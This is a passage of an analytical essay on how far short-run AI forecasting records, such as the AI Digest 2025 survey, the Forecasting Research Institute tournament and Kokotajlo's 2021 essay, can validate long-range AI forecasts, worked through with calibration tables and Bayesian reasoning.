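5. If the benchmark can no longer measure the best models, stop at the last reliable result and report anything later as "at least" that much.

The frozen result shows how the forecast did on its original terms, and the corrected result is usually a better guide to how fast AI is improving. Neither is enough alone, because a forecaster shouldn't keep credit for matching a number that turned out to be wrong, and she shouldn't be able to choose whichever revision suits her.

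When a new benchmark replaces an old one, the grader can connect them by testing the same models on both. Suppose a model has a time horizon of four hours on the old benchmark and two hours on the new one, and its successor reaches four hours on the new one. The successor is one doubling ahead, but comparing its four hours with the older model's four hours on the old benchmark would suggest no improvement. The grader should test several models on both benchmarks, because the ratio between the two results may vary from model to model. If it does, no single conversion will work, and the grader should start a new series.

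## What one year's results say about longer-range AI forecasts

People often look up a forecaster's record to decide whether to believe her forecasts about AI ten years from now. Nobody can grade those forecasts yet, so the only evidence is how she did over shorter periods. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, asked whether near-term results could validate forecasts that look more than five years ahead, and left the question open. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still treats it as an open problem, since forecasters can't build a record on AGI itself.

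Some evidence now exists, mainly from a survey about 2025 and a tournament that began in 2022.

### The 2025 survey

In late 2024, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, invited people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. According to *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), 421 people took part before the survey closed on January 20, 2025. They could skip any question.

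Epoch AI reports that most of the survey's respondents found it through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts. They weren't a cross-section of the public or of AI researchers. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

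| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 matches a human expert's solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
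| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast seems almost perfect partly by coincidence. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best known score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was around 30% too low, and the median after it was around 10% too high. The overall median fell between them, so it depended on how many people happened to answer before the news.

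Some of the starting values were also wrong or out of date. The organisers told people that the best Cybench score was 35%, but *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* acknowledges that OpenAI's o1 had already scored 45% in a US government test. The revenue figure of $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by December the three companies' total was nearer $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the $4.7 billion people saw. If they had seen $6.4 billion and applied the same multiple, the forecast would have been about $22 billion, so the outdated figure can explain roughly 40% of the shortfall. The rest came from revenue growing almost fivefold in a year, more than the 3.4 times implied by the median forecast.

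### The verdict depends on the questions

Respondents could also give an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Epoch AI published the results for each question, and I have combined them here.

| Questions counted | Median forecasts within 20% of the outcome | 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The five benchmarks | 4 of 5 | 81% |
| Revenue and public concern | 0 of 2 | 65% |
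| All seven | 4 of 7 | 77% |

These forecasters look accurate and almost perfectly calibrated on the benchmarks alone, but inaccurate and overconfident on revenue and public concern alone.

The forecasters erred in different directions on different questions. They expected AI companies to earn about half of what those companies actually earned, and they expected the public to worry about technology three times as much as it did. A critic could use the same survey to argue that AI enthusiasts underestimate AI or that they overestimate how much other people care about it.

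The organisers also asked whether OpenAI would raise its models' official risk levels in four areas. OpenAI dropped the persuasion area and raised the level in the other three. The median probabilities for those three were 60%, 30% and 65%, which give a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%. The 30% was for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, where many respondents had doubted that AI could give much help to people without expertise.

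Individual rankings hide similar differences. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third overall in the survey. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that she had "completely bombed" the revenue question, forecasting about $17 billion. She also overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath.

### Many forecasts, few surprises

Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because they all reflect the same general ability. A single advance in training can therefore determine whether a forecaster does well on all of them, so they amount to fewer than five separate tests.

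If success on any two of the five benchmark forecasts had a correlation of 0.5, then by the effective-number formula the five would carry as much information as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent forecasts.

A large number of respondents doesn't solve the problem, because the 906 intervals combined in the table above cover only seven outcomes. If the three companies' revenue had only tripled, many of the intervals that missed would have contained the answer, and the same people would have looked much better calibrated.

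Several years of results from a single boom wouldn't help much either. An optimist and a sceptic would each build up a long record, but most of it would reflect the same disagreement.

### Agreeing about next year

People with very different views of the 2030s did about equally well in the survey. On the benchmark questions, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 averaged −0.014, and those who expected them later averaged 0.059, where higher is better. Individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, so the gap is tiny, and chance alone would often produce one at least as large (p = 0.39).

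The first group tended to predict higher scores than the second. High forecasts helped on Cybench but hurt on SWE-bench Verified, so a general tendency to aim high or low gave no consistent advantage.

The groups can also disagree about what a benchmark score means. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. A large part of their disagreement is about how much we can infer from benchmarks about how far AI still has to go, rather than about how fast scores will rise.

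Suppose Anna and Ben agree that AI systems can complete eight-hour tasks today, and that this length will double every six months. They disagree about how long the tasks must be before AI can take over research. Each expects this to take:

time until automation = doublings still needed × time per doubling

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for next year | 32 hours | 32 hours |
| Task length needed | About 1,000 hours | About 1 million hours |
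| Doublings still needed | 7 | 17 |
| Time until automation | 3.5 years | 8.5 years |

Anna and Ben will get the same score next year, whatever happens. If each doubling turns out to take nine months, both should move their dates back, Anna's to 5.25 years and Ben's to 12.75. That result would be useful to both, but it wouldn't show whose date is better.

Forecasters do revise the second part of this calculation. Daniel Kokotajlo had thought AI would need to handle three-year tasks to automate coding. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he lowered this to one-year tasks because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly half a year if task lengths double every four months. His judgment may be right, but a forecaster's scores on benchmark questions don't measure how good she is at making this kind of judgment.

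### A tournament about existential risk

The Forecasting Research Institute designed a tournament partly to find out whether people who forecast the near future accurately tend to hold particular beliefs about the long run. From June to October 2022, it brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They forecast events in the next few years and the chance of catastrophes by 2100, and tried to persuade one another.

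By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had badly underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
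| Best score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI because they expected faster progress. They also expected faster progress in climate technology, but there it made their forecasts less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Over all the questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, but either could have come out ahead with a different mix of AI and climate technology questions.

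Both groups easily beat a sample of educated people from the public. However, the typical participant didn't beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on those. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but it didn't clearly beat the rule that extended the trend.

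The institute then compared people's short-run accuracy with their estimates of risk by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate people were about as worried about AI as the least accurate.

This result shows only that accurate short-run forecasters disagree with one another about the long run as much as everyone else does, so we can't settle the argument by asking which side they are on. They may still be better than others at long-run forecasting, but nobody can check that yet because the outcomes for 2100 are unknown.

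A weak link between skill and belief could also have gone unnoticed. If the Good Judgment Project's reliability formula applies here, scores on 38 questions have a reliability of about 0.41. Unreliable scores make the measured correlation smaller, so a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.19. With 169 people, chance typically moves a correlation by about 0.08. A true correlation of 0.3 would therefore probably have been visible, but one of 0.1 would not.

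### Surprises on the expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters. In late 2025 it asked them about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

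One reader pointed out that the hard set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. At the time of the survey, the best models had solved one each. The Wilson interval for five out of 15 runs from about 15% to 58%, so the score is a very rough measure of the model's ability. The experts still underestimated progress, but four more solved problems are weak evidence that progress was five years faster than they thought.

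A similar surprise came the following spring. The panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon for the end of 2026, starting from 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

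The longer forecasts are harder to judge. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year means doubling about every seven months. At that rate, AI would reach eight-hour tasks around September 2027, but the median expert gave 2030. Perhaps the experts expected progress to slow down, or perhaps the two medians came from different people. Either way, we can't tell from a good or bad result for 2026 whether progress will slow in 2028.

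Assuming AGI arrives this century, the panel's experts gave a median date of 2050 and its superforecasters 2047. Under their definition, AI would have to outperform a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. People can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still think AI will take decades to meet such a demanding standard.

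Over the nine months to spring 2026, panellists somewhat raised their ratings of AI's likely impact by 2040, on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. That seems a reasonable update from less than a year of evidence.

### Errors that point one way

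An unstable track record, such as Cotra's recent one, needs different treatment from a consistently biased one. In 2025 she overestimated progress on most benchmarks. In January 2026 she published new forecasts, including a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon METR would report by the end of the year. A month later, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026) that her software forecasts already felt much too conservative. Anyone who had lowered those forecasts to correct for her 2025 errors would have made them worse.

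Ed Zitron, a writer and prominent AI sceptic, appears to be an example of the second. Luu reviewed his predictions in 2026, and the errors Luu describes are all in the same direction. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew by 22% both that year and the next. He also said that Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini assistant was so unrealistic that its chief executive should be fired. Gemini had 750 million users by the deadline.

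Luu's review can't give us a reliable hit rate, because he decided what to include. He asked ChatGPT for a list of predictions without telling it to favour hits or misses, read the posts it linked to, and removed entries he thought it had misread. He also removed predictions that nobody could prove wrong or that were almost certain to come true, including one that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. He had a good reason to exclude it, since a company that loses money has few other options, but OpenAI did raise the money, so the record is missing a correct prediction. Luu is also openly scornful of Zitron and says his own post almost certainly contains errors.

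Selection doesn't explain as easily why all eight errors go in the same direction, though a different list could have included cases where Zitron was too optimistic about AI. If the errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, all eight would go the same way less than 1% of the time. But they aren't independent, because most of them follow from his belief that AI has stopped improving and that the business behind it can't last, so we should count them as closer to one large mistake than many small ones.

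For a long-range forecast, that one mistake matters more than Cotra's misses. If someone's prediction for 2035 depends on AI having stalled in 2024, evidence against the stall is also evidence against the prediction. Some of Zitron's supporters reply that he is early, not wrong. That could still be true of a financial crash, and Luu accepts that some AI companies may lose value. But the reply is a much weaker defence of the claim that the models wouldn't improve, because they already have.

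When the panels missed on AI benchmarks, they also tended to underestimate progress, so it's sensible to expect their next benchmark forecasts to be a bit low. But of the 12 predictions about 2025 that Taylor graded, I count nine that expected too much from AI. One person predicted a score of 75% on a difficult test called Humanity's Last Exam, and the best model got about 37%. Taylor collected striking public statements, while the institute asked a chosen panel fixed questions. So we should adjust a forecast for the bias of the person or group that made it, not for a bias we assume all forecasters share.

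### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Some people trust Kokotajlo's long-range forecasts because of a single early success. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay on how AI might develop year by year.

A reader who went back to Daniel Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like" in 2025 found it surprisingly prescient. Kokotajlo had anticipated elaborate systems built around language models, a wave of investment in apps that didn't quite work, a relative lull in 2024, and AI's trouble with acting independently. The reader also credited him with foreseeing the turn to reasoning models and the long argument over whether language models really understand anything. But he expected AI to match expert players of the board game Diplomacy in 2025, and Meta's Cicero was already playing at a strong human level in 2022.

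Kokotajlo's essay is difficult to score because it tells a story without giving a probability for each event, and a sympathetic reader will remember the parts that came true. It also needs to be compared with what other people expected at the time. Kokotajlo recalls that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic thought it seemed about right when he wrote it, so some of his advantage may have come from knowing what insiders already believed. One reader asked whether he had predicted unusually well or had simply paid attention to the right things before most people did. One reply was that paying attention to the right things early is how people make unusually good predictions. That's fair, but the advantage will be smaller now that so many people are paying attention.

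We also noticed the essay because it did well. Suppose one in 20 people who write such essays has exceptional insight, and half of those with it would write an essay this accurate. Suppose one in 20 of the others would do so by luck. Out of 800 writers, 20 would succeed through insight and 38 through luck. A successful essay would then raise the chance that its writer has exceptional insight from 5% to about 34%, but luck would still be the more likely explanation.

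A second test, chosen before anyone knows the result, can add a lot of evidence. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* puts Kokotajlo 41st of 413 people in the 2025 survey, just inside the top tenth. If exceptional forecasters finish in the top tenth four times as often as others, this result raises the 34% to about 67%. The 34% and the factor of four are invented, but they show why a fairly good result on a list that everyone answered can be nearly as strong evidence as a spectacular success that we found afterwards. AI Digest has repeated the survey for 2026, with questions about benchmarks, revenue and public opinion, which will soon provide a third test.

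None of these tests covers the most important part of AI 2027. Kokotajlo himself says the scenario's events are harder to predict than the essay's. The essay described fairly ordinary growth in AI's abilities, while AI 2027 describes about two years of that and then an explosive acceleration.

### How far to let a record count

People who ignore track records still have to decide whom to believe about the 2030s, and will probably rely on job titles, confidence or a persuasive style. Past accuracy has at least predicted future accuracy in tournaments, and did so better than reasoning tests. Many long-range forecasts also make claims about the next year or two, so we can check part of a forecast for 2035 against what happened in 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, partly to find out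 which kinds of forecasters do best on them.

The main disagreements about the 2030s may concern things that short-run questions don't test, such as how capable AI must be to replace researchers, or whether progress will suddenly accelerate or stall. The existential risk tournament was a direct attempt to find a link between short-run accuracy and longer-range forecasts, and it found none. Even short-run skill is hard to detect. Aldous found that 100 questions weren't enough to identify the most accurate forecasters.

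I think both arguments are right about different cases. What matters is whether two people's long-range views led them to expect different things in the short run:

new odds = old odds × (chance the first view gave the result / chance the second view gave it)

Anna and Ben gave the same chance to every result for next year, so the ratio is 1 and the odds between them don't change. But in the tournament, the experts gave the four AI outcomes probabilities between two and four times as high as the superforecasters did. Multiplied together, the four ratios favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to one. However, the outcomes share a cause, so with a correlation of 0.5 they count as only 1.6 independent results, and a rough adjustment lowers the ratio to about five to one.

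Five to one is strong evidence about which forecasters understood the speed of AI progress between 2022 and 2025. To apply it to the risk of catastrophe by 2100, we would have to assume that the same understanding produced their estimates of that risk, and the near-zero correlations don't support that assumption.

The tournament's next set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The 2030 results will show whether the people who were most accurate over three years were also the most accurate over eight.
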